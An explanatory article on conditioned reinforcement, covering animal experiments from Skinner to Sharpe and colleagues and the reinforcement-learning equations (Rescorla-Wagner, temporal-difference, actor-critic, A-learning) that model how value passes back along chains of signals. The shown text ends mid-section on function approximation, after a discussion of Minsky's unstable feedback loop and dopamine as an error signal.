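# Conditioned reinforcement and how it goes wrong in animals and learning machines

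## What is a conditioned reinforcer, and how is one demonstrated?

A conditioned reinforcer is a signal that strengthens the behaviour producing it because the learner has come to associate the signal with another reinforcer, such as food. Older books call it a secondary reinforcer. One example is the dog trainer's clicker, a small plastic box that makes a sharp noise. The noise means nothing to a new dog, so the trainer clicks, gives the dog food, and repeats this a few dozen times. After that, the click can help reinforce behaviour. If the trainer clicks the moment the dog sits, the dog sits more readily afterwards, even though the food arrives several seconds after the click.

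Animals learn poorly from a reward that comes even seconds late, and much of what they need comes only at the end of a long run of behaviour. An immediate signal that acts as a reward can bridge a short delay, and a series of such signals can bridge a long one. Designers of reinforcement-learning programs, which learn by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as they can, face the same problem and solve it in a closely related way.

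### Learning about signals and learning about actions

A conditioned reinforcer such as the click depends on two kinds of learning. Noba's teaching text *Conditioning and Learning* explains that in classical, or Pavlovian, conditioning an animal learns to associate stimuli with significant events, while in instrumental, or operant, conditioning it learns to associate its own behaviour with them. The dog learns through Pavlovian conditioning that clicks precede food, which makes the click a reinforcer. The click can then strengthen sitting through instrumental conditioning, as the dog learns that sitting produces clicks.

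Reinforcement is any consequence that makes the preceding behaviour more frequent, and punishment is any consequence that makes it less frequent. Ending something unpleasant also reinforces behaviour. For example, a rat will press a lever that switches off an electric shock. Food and the end of pain are primary reinforcers because they work without prior learning. It is less clear what else belongs on the list. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2025) starts with food, water, sexual partners and the avoidance of pain. He thinks there is enough evidence to add company and curiosity, because very young children seek company and show curiosity without prompting.

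Much of the experimental work descends from a box that the American psychologist B. F. Skinner described in *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938). The box contains a lever, a food tray and a magazine, a dispenser that drops a pellet into the tray with an audible noise. A hungry rat presses the lever, the magazine sounds, and the rat goes to the tray and eats. In one small experiment with this box, food reinforced pressing when it followed a press, but merely receiving food did very little. Skinner took a rat that had almost stopped pressing (two presses in 25 minutes) and released three pellets without requiring any response. The rat pressed only five times in the next 18 minutes. Skinner then let three presses earn a pellet each and disconnected the magazine again, after which the rat pressed a good deal more.

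Disconnecting the magazine produces extinction, the decline of a learned response when the outcome that supported it no longer follows. Four rats that had each earned food with about 100 presses came back the next day to a lever that did nothing. They pressed fast at first, then in bursts and pauses, and within the hour had slowed to a low rate. When one of them returned two days later, with no further training, it began pressing many times faster than at the end of the extinction session. Psychologists call this spontaneous recovery, and it is an early hint that extinction suppresses a response without erasing what the animal learned.

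The rat's routine in the box is also a simple chain. Bouton, in *Learning and Behavior*, defines a behaviour chain as a sequence held together by signals, each of which reinforces the behaviour before it and sets the occasion for the behaviour after it. The magazine's noise reinforces the lever press and sends the rat to the tray. Skinner trained his rats to go to the tray at the noise before he gave them a working lever, and he found that many then learned to press almost at once, often from a single rewarded press. "I had unwittingly conditioned the sound of the dispenser as a reinforcer," he wrote in a retrospective in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*. He had argued in 1938 that without this training, time would pass between the press and the food, and the food would lose much of its effect.

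The noise's double role makes chains of behaviour possible, but it also makes conditioned reinforcement hard to prove. When a signal keeps behaviour going, the experimenter has to work out whether it is reinforcing the response before it or cueing the one after it.

### Why responding in extinction is weak evidence

The obvious test is to take the food away and leave the signal. In 1938 the psychologist Richard Bugelski trained rats to press a lever that produced a click and then a food pellet. He then stopped the food for all the rats but kept the click for only some of them. The rats that still heard the click pressed more before they gave up. Textbooks presented this result as a demonstration that the click had become a reward.

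The click may have reinforced the extra presses, but two other explanations fit equally well. First, the silent test is less like training. A rat whose lever still clicks has lost only the food, whereas a rat with a silent lever has lost both the food and the click. The rat with the silent lever may stop sooner because the change is easier to notice, whether or not the click was ever rewarding. Second, the click may cue the rat's next action. In training, the rat went to the tray after each click and then pressed again. A click that merely restarts this routine would produce extra presses without rewarding any of them.

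Robert Bolles tested whether a click acts as a reward or as a cue in *Is the "click" a token reward?* (1961). Rats learned to press two bars for food. One group got more food by staying on the same bar after each reward, the other by switching bars. In extinction, only one bar clicked. If the click had worked as a reward, both groups should have preferred that bar. Instead, their preference depended on what the bar had come to signal during training. Clicks may still be rewarding in some cases, but an animal can press more or less in extinction for reasons unrelated to reward, so Bugelski's design cannot prove that they are.

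An earlier experiment at the University of Oklahoma came closer to good evidence, partly by accident. Hulicka (1956), in *Learning During Extinction*, gave 48 rats a box with a chain and two bars, each of which clicked whenever a rat moved it. For one group of 16, only the chain ever opened the door to food, and it did so on 90 trials. In extinction these rats pulled the chain 257 times on average, but they also moved the two bars 74 times, though neither had ever opened the door. Across the 32 rats that had at least one device that had never opened the door, responses on those devices rose from about 3.4 in the first tenth of extinction to 6.5, then fell to 2.1. Hulicka thought responses rose because the rats were learning, with the click as the reward, and fell because the click lost its power to reward once it was no longer paired with food. The rise and fall fits conditioned reinforcement,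 but there was no silent bar for comparison, and a rat whose usual response has failed will try other things anyway. Hulicka rightly called the conclusions tentative.

### The new-response test

A better design tests whether the signal can reinforce a response that has never earned the animal food. If pressing a lever has never produced a pellet, the signal can't be prolonging an old habit, and the animal can't be pressing because the test resembles sessions in which pressing earned food.

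Skinner had already run a version of this test. He gave four rats 60 pairings of the magazine's noise with food, without involving the lever. On the test day he connected the lever to an empty magazine, so that for the first time a press produced the noise, but no food. The rats pressed roughly as many times as rats in extinction after a comparable amount of earlier reward, though they never reached the fast rate at which ordinary extinction begins. Skinner compared the records to flattened extinction curves. He also expected the effect to be temporary, because each noise without food weakens the noise's power to reward.

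This result is much harder to explain away than Bugelski's, but there was no comparison group whose lever produced an equally loud but meaningless sound. The four rats may therefore have pressed because noise excites them or because they like it. *Preconditioned cues have no value* (Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum, 2017) ruled out these explanations by comparing two sounds in the same rats. Over four days, the rats heard one ten-second sound 48 times, each time before two sucrose pellets, and a different sound 48 times with nothing after it. The experimenters then removed the food magazine from the box and put in two levers. One lever played two seconds of the sucrose sound, and the other played two seconds of the other sound. In a 30-minute session, the rats pressed more for the sucrose sound.

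The design rules out several other explanations. Both sounds were equally familiar, so neither novelty nor a general liking for noise can explain the difference. General excitement would have raised pressing on both levers. With the magazine gone, the rats could no longer respond to the sound by going to the tray, as they had before. The design does not show whether a rat presses for the sound itself or because it still expects sucrose to follow. Settling that requires a different experiment, in which the food is made unattractive before the test.

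### Signals that gain power from other signals

Conditioned reinforcement is easy to confuse with second-order conditioning, which Pavlov had already observed. In an experiment that Skinner recounts, a dog already salivated to a metronome that had preceded food. The experimenter showed the dog a black square for ten seconds and started the metronome 15 seconds later, with no food. After ten pairings, the dog salivated a little at the square alone. In second-order conditioning, a signal comes to elicit a response because it has been paired with another signal, even though it has never been paired with food. This is Pavlovian learning because the dog does nothing to make the square appear, whereas in conditioned reinforcement the signal must strengthen a response that produces it.

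Experiments with proper controls have since supported Pavlov's effect, which Skinner thought "probably suspect". Skinner reasonably argued that a dog which repeatedly gets the square and the metronome without food ought to learn that the square means no food. In *Temporal factors in the extinction of fear in inbred mouse strains*, mice first learned to fear a tone that came with shock. The next day, one group heard a burst of white noise just before the tone, five times and without shock, while another group heard the noise five times alone. The first group came to freeze at the noise, and still froze more than the second in a test two days later. A second-order signal can also keep its effect after the signal it was learned from has lost its own. Rigoli describes experiments in which rats learned to fear one signal through shock and a second signal through the first. The second signal still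 frightened the rats after the experimenters had presented the first without shock until the rats stopped reacting to it.

Sharpe and colleagues tested whether a sound linked to sucrose only through another sound can reward a response. For 15 rats, they first paired sound B with sucrose and then played sound A just before B, without sucrose. These rats later pressed a lever to hear A about as much as to hear B. For another 22 rats, they played A before B first and paired B with sucrose only afterwards. These rats went to the food port when they heard A, so they had evidently linked it to sucrose through B, but they would not press a lever to hear it.

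So a signal can lead an animal to expect food and still fail to reward what the animal does. Sharpe and colleagues speculate that A failed because it never preceded anything that had value at the time. The order of the tests is unlikely to explain the result, because the 15 rats in the other arrangement also worked for A before B and pressed for A readily. For chains, the finding suggests that reward spreads backwards from things the learner already values, and that knowing accurately what follows what may not be enough to spread it.

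### Keeping behaviour going with signals and tokens

New-response tests give clean evidence, but only briefly, because the signal loses its power during the session. To study conditioned reinforcers that last, experimenters continue to give food, but only intermittently. In a chained schedule, the animal works through several stages, each with its own signal, and gets food only at the end of the last one. For example, a pigeon pecks a red key until it turns green, then pecks the green key until grain arrives. In a second-order schedule, the animal repeats one unit of work, gets a brief signal after each unit, and gets food only after several units. The mice in *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior* had to make 1, 3, 10 or 30 responses, in random order, for one second of a light and sound that had been paired with sucrose. Every fourth completed unit also brought sucrose,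 so the mice made 11 responses per signal on average and about 44 per sucrose delivery.

Animals on such schedules do a great deal of work for little food. Whether the brief signals sustain that work by acting as rewards is again disputable. In 1966 the pharmacologist Roger Kelleher flashed a white light after each timed unit of work, and animals generally sped up towards the end of each unit only if the light also accompanied food. This suggests that the light acted as a reward. However, *The effects of a novel stimulus change on responding in extinction* reports that several later experimenters found the same pattern with lights that had never accompanied food, or found no difference between the two kinds of light. A flash that divides time into regular pieces may be enough to organise the work. Signals in a chained schedule raise a related problem, because each one also indicates how far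 off the food is.

Tokens make conditioned reinforcement easy to see, because an animal can pick them up, hoard them and fight over them. John Wolfe ran the best-known token experiments at Yale with six young chimpanzees and published them in 1936. *Payday for Primates* (Natural History, 1947) reports that the chimpanzees learned to put a white poker chip into a vending machine that delivered one grape per chip. Brass slugs fit the slot but produced no grapes. At first the animals grabbed both, but within days they scrambled for the chips, stole them from one another and left the slugs on the floor. Wolfe then gave them a second machine with a weighted handle, which they lifted as readily for chips as for grapes, but not when the machine held slugs. A male named Moos got 185 chips in ten minutes by lifting the 18-pound handle, brushing each chip to the floor to save time.

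The slugs matter because they were as easy to handle and as interesting to look at as the chips, so only the chips' buying power can account for the difference. Individual chimpanzees responded differently to delay. Velt stopped working when he had to hold his chips for an hour, whereas Moos and a female named Bimba worked for chips they could not spend until the next day. The animals also learned several currencies. A blue chip bought two grapes, a red one a drink of water and a yellow one a ride back to the home cage, and thirsty chimpanzees chose red chips over white and blue ones. Brosnan and de Waal (2005) accept the general result that chimpanzees can relate a food's value to a token and respond to the two in similar ways.

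Some writers took this as evidence of symbolic thought. Skinner disagreed, and in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 21* he recalled training a rat to behave in a similar way to show that operant conditioning could explain it. Wolfe's chips could always be exchanged for something eventually, so the chimpanzees' work does not show that they wanted chips for their own sake. One observation suggests that Moos, at least, did not. When he received 30 chips before he started, he lifted the handle 13 times instead of his usual hundred or more, as though he had enough.

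### The same ideas in a machine

In computer reinforcement learning, the agent is whatever learns and chooses, whether the rat or the program. A state is the situation the agent is in, such as standing at the lever or hearing the click, and an action is something it can do there. Reward is the machine's primary reinforcer, a number the agent receives when things go well or badly, and its designers decide what earns it. Value is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come from a given state.

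Rigoli uses a kitchen example to show why reward and value need separate names. Someone in a kitchen believes that opening the fridge will lead to a chocolate bar nine times out of ten. The chocolate has a reward of ten and the fridge a reward of zero. The fridge still has high value to a person who wants chocolate, because being there makes chocolate likely. In these terms, a conditioned reinforcer is usually described as a signal that, like reaching the fridge, puts the agent in a state of higher value and so strengthens whatever action produced the signal.

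Rigoli thinks this translation leaves something out. He argues that conditioned reinforcement can change the reward function itself, the list of what counts as good, so that an animal comes to treat the signal as an end rather than only a means. In an ordinary learning program, the designers fix the rewards and only the program's estimates change. The two accounts predict much the same behaviour while the signal still leads to food. Their predictions differ when the signal stops leading to food, or when the food is no longer worth having.

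Normally extinction corrects this. A click that no longer brings food stops working as a reward, as it did for Skinner's rats, and the learner stops pursuing it. Two kinds of failure occur when extinction does not happen or is too weak. The first is over-avoidance, in which an animal or a program keeps away from something although the danger is absent or too small to justify it. Signals of danger work as punishers just as signals of food work as rewards. Rigoli cites rats that avoid pressing a lever when the press produces a signal they associate with shock. A learner that always avoids such a signal never finds out that the shock has stopped. The second failure is runaway reward-seeking, in which a learner keeps pursuing a signal, or pursues it more, after doing so has stopped serving the outcome the signal stood for. It does this even though it meets the signal repeatedly and could discover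 that nothing good follows.

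## How does value pass from a reward to the signals before it?

If a light regularly comes before a click, and the click before food, a rat has to learn about the light from the click, which is not itself food. Psychologists and computer scientists describe this kind of learning with a small family of equations. In each of them, the learner corrects its expectation by a fraction of the difference between what it expected and what it got.

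### Learning from surprise

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published the best-known equation of this kind in 1972. *Learning to predict*, a chapter of the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, sets it out in a simplified form. Each signal has a weight, which starts at zero. The learner adds up the weights of all the signals present to get its prediction, and when the trial ends it adjusts each of those weights:

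change in weight = η × (r − prediction)

Here r is the reward, say 1 for food and 0 for none, and η is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, a click followed by food has a weight of 0.5 after one trial, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three, because each pairing halves the gap between the weight and the reward. If the food stops, the difference turns negative and the weight halves with each trial.

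The rule explains some results that a count of pairings cannot. Suppose a tone already predicts food perfectly, and the experimenter adds a light to the tone before the same food. The prediction is already 1, so there is no error and the light gains no weight. Animals do respond less to such a light than to one trained alone with the same number of pairings, an effect called blocking that Leon Kamin described in 1968. Now suppose the tone and the light have each been trained separately to a weight of 1, and the experimenter presents them together with the usual amount of food. The prediction is 2 and the reward is 1, so both weights should fall. Rescorla found in 1970 that animals responded less to each signal after this extra training, even though every trial had ended in food.

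The rule does not explain why animals are slow to learn about a signal they have already met many times on its own. They expected no food on those early trials and got none, so the rule predicts no change in the signal's weight and no delay in later learning. A more serious failure for chains is that the rule ties a signal only to the reward that directly follows it. Pavlov's black square was followed only by the metronome, so the rule always gives it a weight of zero, yet the dog came to salivate at it.

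### Predicting more than the next event

Temporal-difference (TD) learning fixes this by having the learner predict value instead, where each step of delay multiplies a later reward by the discount factor γ. *Learning to predict* suggests reading γ as an animal's chance of surviving each step. If that chance is 90%, a reward two steps away is worth 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, times as much as the same reward now.

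A learner can't wait to see its whole future before it corrects an estimate. It uses the value of the next situation as a stand-in for everything that will follow, and computes the TD error, written δ:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) then changes by η × δ. Updating one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. If γ is zero, only immediate reward counts, and the rule reduces to Rescorla and Wagner's.

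The prediction error explains how the black square gained value without food. When the metronome already has a value of 1 and γ is 0.9, the step from square to metronome produces an error of 0.9, which raises the square's value. The gain should not last, because the metronome itself loses value with every trial that ends without food. *Learning to predict* cites a 1994 experiment in which the new signal at first excited responding but came to inhibit it after more pairings of this sort. Skinner was therefore right to doubt Pavlov's result in the long run, though not for the first few trials.

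A chain of three signals shows how value travels. S1 leads to S2, S2 leads to S3, and leaving S3 brings food worth 1. All values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. On each trial the learner updates S1, then S2, then S3, as it passes through them.

| After trial | V(S1) | V(S2) | V(S3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
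| 4 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| Limit | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

On the first trial, all three signals start at zero, so the steps from S1 to S2 and from S2 to S3 produce no error, and only S3 changes. On the second, S3 is worth 0.5, so the error at S2 is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and S2 rises by half of that, to 0.225. S1 first changes on the third trial, when its error is 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.20. Value moves back one signal per trial, so in a chain of twenty signals the first would stay at zero until the twentieth trial.

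Loss of value travels back through the chain just as slowly. If the food stops after the values have reached their limits, S3 drops to 0.5 on the first unfed trial, while S1 and S2 do not change. S2 starts to fall on the second trial. S1 stays at 0.81 until the third, when it drops to about 0.71, even though the learner has already gone through the chain twice without food.

Positive errors reward this kind of learner. Arriving at S3 produces a positive error only while S3 is worth more than the learner expected at S2. Once the values settle, every error is zero, and the learner learns nothing from a fully expected signal, however valuable it is.

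### From values to actions

So far the learner only predicts. An actor-critic program also chooses actions, and it has two parts. The critic estimates values as above. The actor stores a preference for each action in each situation and tends to choose the actions with higher preferences. Both parts learn from the critic's error. If an action leads somewhere better than expected, the critic raises its estimate of the situation's value, and the actor raises its preference for that action in that situation.

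In one common version, the preference for the chosen action changes by the actor's learning rate, times δ, times β, times one minus the probability of choosing that action. β sets how strongly the learner favours its best option. On the second trial of the chain, the error at S2 is 0.45. If the rat was equally likely to press or to rear up and happened to press, then with a learning rate of 0.5 and a β of 1, its preference for pressing rises by about 0.11. The rat has had no food yet on this trial, so reaching S3 has acted as a conditioned reinforcer. If the rat had already been pressing 95% of the time, the same error would have added only a tenth as much.

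Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist (2020), in *A-learning*, propose a different arrangement, which they designed for animals. Their model learns from triplets: a stimulus s, a behaviour b, and the stimulus s′ that comes next. Every stimulus has a primary value u, fixed by the animal's genes, and a learned value w. Every pairing of a stimulus with a behaviour also has its own value, v. After each triplet the model makes two corrections:

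change in w(s) = αw × [u(s′) + w(s′) − w(s)]

change in v(s→b) = αv × [u(s′) + w(s′) − v(s→b)]

The two α's are learning rates. The first equation gives the value of the signal and applies whatever the animal did, while the second gives the value of a response and applies only to the response the animal made. If a rat sometimes presses a lever and gets a pellet, and sometimes rears and gets nothing, the lever's value reflects the mix of both outcomes, but pressing comes to have a higher value than rearing. A third equation uses the response values to calculate the probability of each response, which is e raised to the power βv, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the available responses. With β at 1, a rat for which pressing is worth 2 and rearing 0 would press about 88% of the time.

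Learned value appears beside primary value in both corrections, so a click can reinforce a press just as a pellet does. A two-step chain then develops backward from the food, as in the TD example. Ghirlanda and colleagues point out that this agrees with trainers' experience that animals learn a chain faster when taught its last step first. Neither equation has a discount factor, so in their model a delay matters only if waiting or working carries a penalty. In a chain that loops back on itself, the values can grow without limit unless such penalties limit them.

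The two models make different predictions about what happens after learning seems complete. Suppose a rat has learned to press one lever for food, and the experimenter adds a second lever that yields just as much. In the actor-critic simulation, the rat goes on using the first lever almost exclusively. Food is already expected, so the second lever produces no error and the actor learns nothing about it. In A-learning, each response has its own value, so the second lever's value can catch up with the first's, and the simulated rat ends up using both equally. Ghirlanda and colleagues think this is more realistic, since animals usually divide their responses roughly in proportion to the reward each option yields, but they offer it as a prediction and do not report an experiment.

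Animals rewarded for only some of their responses keep responding longer after rewards stop (extinction) than animals rewarded every time. In A-learning, the sound of a lever press that brings no pellet gains value during such training because food soon follows it too. When the food stops, the sound keeps rewarding the press until it loses that value. The A-learning simulation reproduces this effect with food for every second press, but the actor-critic simulation does not.

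Extinction in behavior chains is a harder test for A-learning. In 1934 Skinner reported that a rat would still go to the food tray at the magazine's noise after it had stopped pressing a lever that no longer did anything, and that the noise alone could bring the pressing back for a time. A-learning reproduces both observations because it changes only the values of events the animal meets. More recently, Eric Thrailkill and Mark Bouton found that extinguishing one response in a two-step chain also weakened the other, which seems to contradict the model. Ghirlanda and colleagues reply that both devices were in the box throughout, so the rats probably tried the other response during extinction and learned that it failed too. In support, they note that the weakening disappeared when the box held only the device for the response being extinguished.

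These successes are limited evidence for the model, because it has several adjustable settings and most of the simulations reproduce results that were already known. The model also records only how good the next event will be, while animals evidently learn something about which event it will be as well.

### Does the brain compute the error?

The equations would be useful for describing behaviour even if nothing in the brain resembled δ, but recordings from dopamine neurons suggest that something does. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that neurons in the midbrain release widely in regions involved in learning and action. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from these neurons in monkeys. An unexpected drop of juice produced a burst of firing. Once a light reliably preceded the juice, the burst came at the light and the juice produced little response. If the juice failed to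 arrive, firing fell below its normal rate at about the moment the juice was due. The TD error is likewise positive for an unexpected reward or signal of reward, near zero for an expected reward, and negative when an expected reward is missing.

Recordings alone cannot show that the bursts cause learning. In 2013 Patricia Janak's group tested this in rats with Kamin's blocking design. One signal already predicted sucrose, so the rats should have learned very little about a second signal presented with it. When the experimenters artificially activated dopamine neurons at the time of the sucrose, the rats did learn about the second signal. The added burst evidently substituted for the surprise that the predicted sucrose no longer caused. *Learning to predict* treats dopamine as the error signal that trains the brain's reward predictions, and the recordings and this experiment are the main evidence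 for that view.

The TD account now faces serious objections. In 2022 Vijay Namboodiri's group measured dopamine release in mice that received drops of sucrose at random times. Under the TD account, each drop should surprise a mouse slightly less as it gets used to the setting, so the dopamine response should stay level or shrink, but it grew. The group proposed that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth finding, and that the animal then looks back to work out what came before them. Supporters of the TD account have replied that some of the group's other findings follow from TD learning if the model represents the time between trials more realistically. The reply is fair, but it also shows how much the predictions depend on what the modeller counts as a situation.

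The other objection comes from signals that predict reward only by inference. In the experiment by Sharpe and colleagues, some rats heard sound A before sound B and only afterwards learned that B preceded sucrose. Psychologists call a sound like A a preconditioned cue. Its value in the TD equation is exactly zero, because V(B) was zero when A led to B and the rats did not hear A again while B was gaining value. Yet the same laboratory had earlier found dopamine neurons firing at preconditioned cues. Defenders of the value account suggested that B might have reminded the rats of A while they ate the sucrose, which would have given A value.

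The lever test was meant to check this suggestion, and the result counts against it, because the rats pressed no more for A than for a sound that predicted nothing. The TD equation implies both this result and the rats' willingness to work for A when B was already valuable before the two were paired.

So the equation fits the lever pressing well, but not the firing of dopamine neurons. Sharpe and colleagues suggest that the firing in such cases may reflect an error in predicting which sound or event comes next, regardless of its value. Their evidence is indirect, since the dopamine recordings came from an earlier experiment and a lever test may miss a small amount of value that neurons can detect. Still, it is now hard to argue that dopamine carries only the TD error for value.

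### Choosing between two chains

Psychologists working with pigeons reached a related idea from the study of choice. Their standard procedure gives a bird two lit keys. Pecking either key occasionally changes its colour and switches off the other, and the bird then works on the remaining key until food comes. The question is how the bird divides its pecks while both keys are available. In 1969 Edmund Fantino proposed that what matters is how much closer to food each colour change brings the bird. The proposal is called delay reduction:

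share of pecks on key A = (T − tA) / [(T − tA) + (T − tB)]

T is the average time to food from the start of the choice stage, and tA and tB are the average times to food from the start of each key's final stage. Suppose each key lets the bird through after 120 seconds on average. With both timers running at random, one of them lets the bird through after about 60 seconds. If the final stages last 30 seconds on A and 60 on B, they average 45, so T is 60 + 45 = 105. Entering A's final stage shortens the average wait by 75 seconds and entering B's shortens it by 45, so the formula predicts that A gets 75/(75 + 45), or 62.5%, of the pecks.

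Now let each key open after only 30 seconds on average, and leave the final stages alone. T falls to 60. Entering B's final stage no longer brings food any closer than it was on average, and the formula sends every peck to A. With openings every 600 seconds, the birds should be nearly indifferent, at 52.5%. A signal's power to reward therefore depends on the situation it replaces as well as on the food it precedes, and the TD error has the same property. (Where a final stage is longer than T, the formula simply assigns all the pecks to the other key. A version published in 1971 also takes into account how often each key pays.)

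Delay to food cannot be the whole explanation. Bell and Williams (2013), in *Conditioned reinforcement in chain schedules when time to reinforcement is held constant*, gave pigeons two three-stage chains. In some phases, the signal in the middle stage indicated whether food would follow for certain or not at all. The overall chance of food and the time to it stayed the same, but the birds pecked faster in the first stage during those phases. Three of the four birds pecked faster there than in the last stage, just before food. Bell and Williams attribute this to the rewarding power of the middle signal. The experiment had only four birds, but it separates the effect of a good signal arriving from the effect of food getting closer, which chains normally confound.

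Another difficulty is that Fantino's formula has no term for how often signals occur, which may affect choice. Shahan, Podlesnik and Jimenez-Gomez (2006), in *Matching and Conditioned Reinforcement Rate*, varied how often each of two options produced a signal for food while keeping the rate of food unchanged. Choice followed the rate of the signals, as it would have followed the rate of food. *The effect of conditioned reinforcement rate on choice* (2007), a review, replied that extra signals in the final stage of a chain do not increase animals' preference for that chain and, if anything, reduce it. The two results may be compatible. Extra signals in a final stage tell the animal nothing new about when food will come, and a TD learner would get no error from them, whereas each signal in the 2006 study marked an improvement.

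### Do signals strengthen behaviour or show the way?

In all these models, a valuable signal strengthens the response that produced it. Shahan (2010), in *Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength*, questions this assumption. An animal might produce a signal because it helps the animal get to food, much as a traveller asks the way to a station, without the signal itself strengthening the response.

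Shahan bases his argument partly on resistance to change, a common measure of a response's strength. Researchers disturb the response, for instance by feeding the animal beforehand, and see how far its rate drops. Responses that earn more food generally drop less. If signals strengthen behaviour as food does, more or better signals should also make a response harder to disturb. In the research Shahan reviews, they appear not to. He also suggests that food itself may guide behaviour without strengthening it, which would make the signpost account a theory of all reinforcement.

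Bolles's experiment with clicking bars had already suggested this, since his rats went wherever the click had come to indicate. In later experiments on choice, animals similarly moved, just after a signal, towards the option it marked as likely to be rewarded next, whether or not the signal had ever been paired with food.

Other evidence is hard to reconcile with the signpost account. In 1991 Ben Williams and Roger Dunn taught rats and pigeons to choose the correct one of two stimuli, and repeatedly switched which was correct. When only half of the correct choices brought a tone and food, and the rest brought nothing, the animals learned slowly. When the unfed correct choices brought the tone alone, the animals made far fewer errors. They even needed fewer food deliveries than when every correct choice earned food. On the added trials no food followed the tone, so it was a poor guide to what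 came next, yet it still had much of food's effect on learning. A tone that had never been paired with food had no consistent effect. If the tone had helped by showing the animals which choice was currently correct, a tone without any history of food should have helped too.

The preconditioned cue is also hard for this account to explain. The sound sent rats to the food port, so if signalling food were enough to make a cue reinforcing, it should have earned some presses.

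de Haan and Simon (2024), in *Reconceptualizing the Interaction of Behavior and Environment*, argue that no experiment can settle the matter, because "response strength" is badly defined. If strength is only another name for how probable a response is, it explains nothing. If it is a hidden quantity behind the probability, researchers infer it from the very behaviour it is meant to explain. They cite a statistical model in which response rate turned out to be a perfect indicator of strength, which leaves the hidden quantity with no work to do. They would rather describe behaviour as changing by selection, much as species do. Their criticism is fair to a good deal of loose writing about strength. It has less force against the learning equations, where a value has a stated starting point and a stated rule for changing, and where one can work out in advance that a sound will support lever pressing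 in one order of training and not in the other.

Experiments can distinguish the two accounts, most directly by making the food unappealing. An animal that no longer wants the food has no use for a signal that only shows the way to it, but any value already stored in the signal should last until the animal has had a chance to revise it. Sharpe and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which rats became ill after eating the food, yet still learned to press a lever for the signal that used to precede it. This is the best evidence that signals can hold value of their own. They also cite evidence that a signal can sometimes reward behaviour through what it brings to mind about the food, so both processes may occur in the same rat. To tell which is responsible in a particular case, an experimenter would have to let the signal follow a new response, make sure that producing the signal neither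 hastens food nor shows where food is, and run the test once when the animal wants the food and once when it does not. If the animal kept responding in both conditions, its behaviour would be hard to explain by the signal's use as a guide.

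## When does a chain of learned rewards become unstable?

If each signal in a chain takes its value from the next one, two signals that keep following each other might drive up each other's value without any food. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky raised this problem in 1961. A TD learner is safe from it if it stores a separate value for every situation, but most modern programs do not, and their values can grow without limit.

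### Minsky's feedback loop

*Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) starts with a machine that tries out responses and a Trainer who sends it a reinforcement signal, Z, after the good ones. On a hard problem, this machine makes little progress if the Trainer can recognise only the complete solution. Minsky therefore routes the Trainer's signals through an extra unit, U, which learns which events have often come before reinforcement, by a process like Pavlovian conditioning. When one of those events occurs, U issues the reinforcement signal itself, so the machine can reward itself for solving part of the problem.

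Minsky's diagram also has a dotted line, the path Z_U, which lets U learn from its own signals. Once a click makes U issue reinforcement, a light that comes before the click can come to do the same, and the machine might then handle a chain of subproblems. But the path also feeds U's output back into U. Minsky wrote that "something must be done to stabilize the system" against this positive feedback loop, but he did not propose a method.

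Minsky also worried that "the values of the system may drift to a 'nonadaptive' condition". Drift differs from runaway growth because a modest value can still be attached to the wrong signal. Drift is also hard to reverse. Minsky thought unlearning especially critical for a learner that has built later knowledge on an early generalisation, because giving up the generalisation means reworking whatever depends on it.

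### Why discounting keeps the loop in check

TD learning contains the path that worried Minsky, because it updates one prediction from another. Suppose a light always leads to a tone, the tone always leads back to the light, and no reward ever comes. With learning rate η, the rule for the light is

new V(light) = (1 − η) × V(light) + η × γ × V(tone)

and the rule for the tone is the same with the names exchanged. Let both values start at 1, with η at 0.5 and γ at 0.9. The light drops to 0.95, the tone to about 0.93, and on the next pass the light drops to 0.89. Each new value is a mixture of the signal's old value and a reduced copy of its partner's. A low value can rise for a while if its partner's is high, but the higher of the two must fall. One pass round the loop leaves it at no more than 1 − η(1 − γ) of its former size, which is 95% here. After 100 passes less than 1% remains.

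Rewards do not upset this. If no step gives a reward above 1, no true value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (Weissmann, Aach and colleagues, 2026) describes the general result for a learner that keeps a table with a separate entry for each action in each situation. A full round of exact updates shrinks the largest error in the table to at most γ times its previous size, so the values approach the correct ones wherever they start. This also deals with drift, so long as the learner keeps revisiting every situation and the reward still matches what its designers want.

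With γ at 1, this protection disappears, and a light and a tone that both start at 1 would stay there for ever. But discounting also weakens the early links of a long chain. With γ at 0.9, the first of twenty signals is worth only about 14% as much as the last. Minsky suspected that the stabilisation problem explained why chaining is so difficult to demonstrate in lower animals, but he gave no evidence, and ordinary discounting might also explain it.

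The values in the loop do grow without limit if the learner counts its own predictions as new reward. Suppose reaching the tone makes U deliver a reward of c × V(tone), and the learner adds the usual discounted prediction to it. The light's value then moves towards (c + γ) × V(tone). With c at 1 and γ at 0.9, the light's value rises from 1 to 1.45, the tone's from 1 to 1.88, and then the light's to 2.51. At this γ, any c above 0.1 causes unlimited growth. Minsky gave no equations for U, so we can't tell whether his machine would have behaved like this.

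His article does describe a program that avoids the mistake, Arthur Samuel's checkers program. It scored a position directly, scored it again by looking several moves ahead, and learned from the sign of the difference. Under this rule, a prediction is not reinforced just for agreeing with a later prediction. The TD error has the same property because it subtracts the value of the current state. Designers can bring the fault back by adding a bonus that an agent can collect by going in circles. According to one theory of addiction, a drug does something similar by adding a positive error at every dose.

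### When situations share parameters

A table is practical only for small problems. A program that learns from a video-game screen meets too many situations to give each its own entry, so it calculates values from features of the situation and a set of adjustable weights. This method, called function approximation, lets the program generalise from situations it has met to similar new ones, but correcting one value also changes others.

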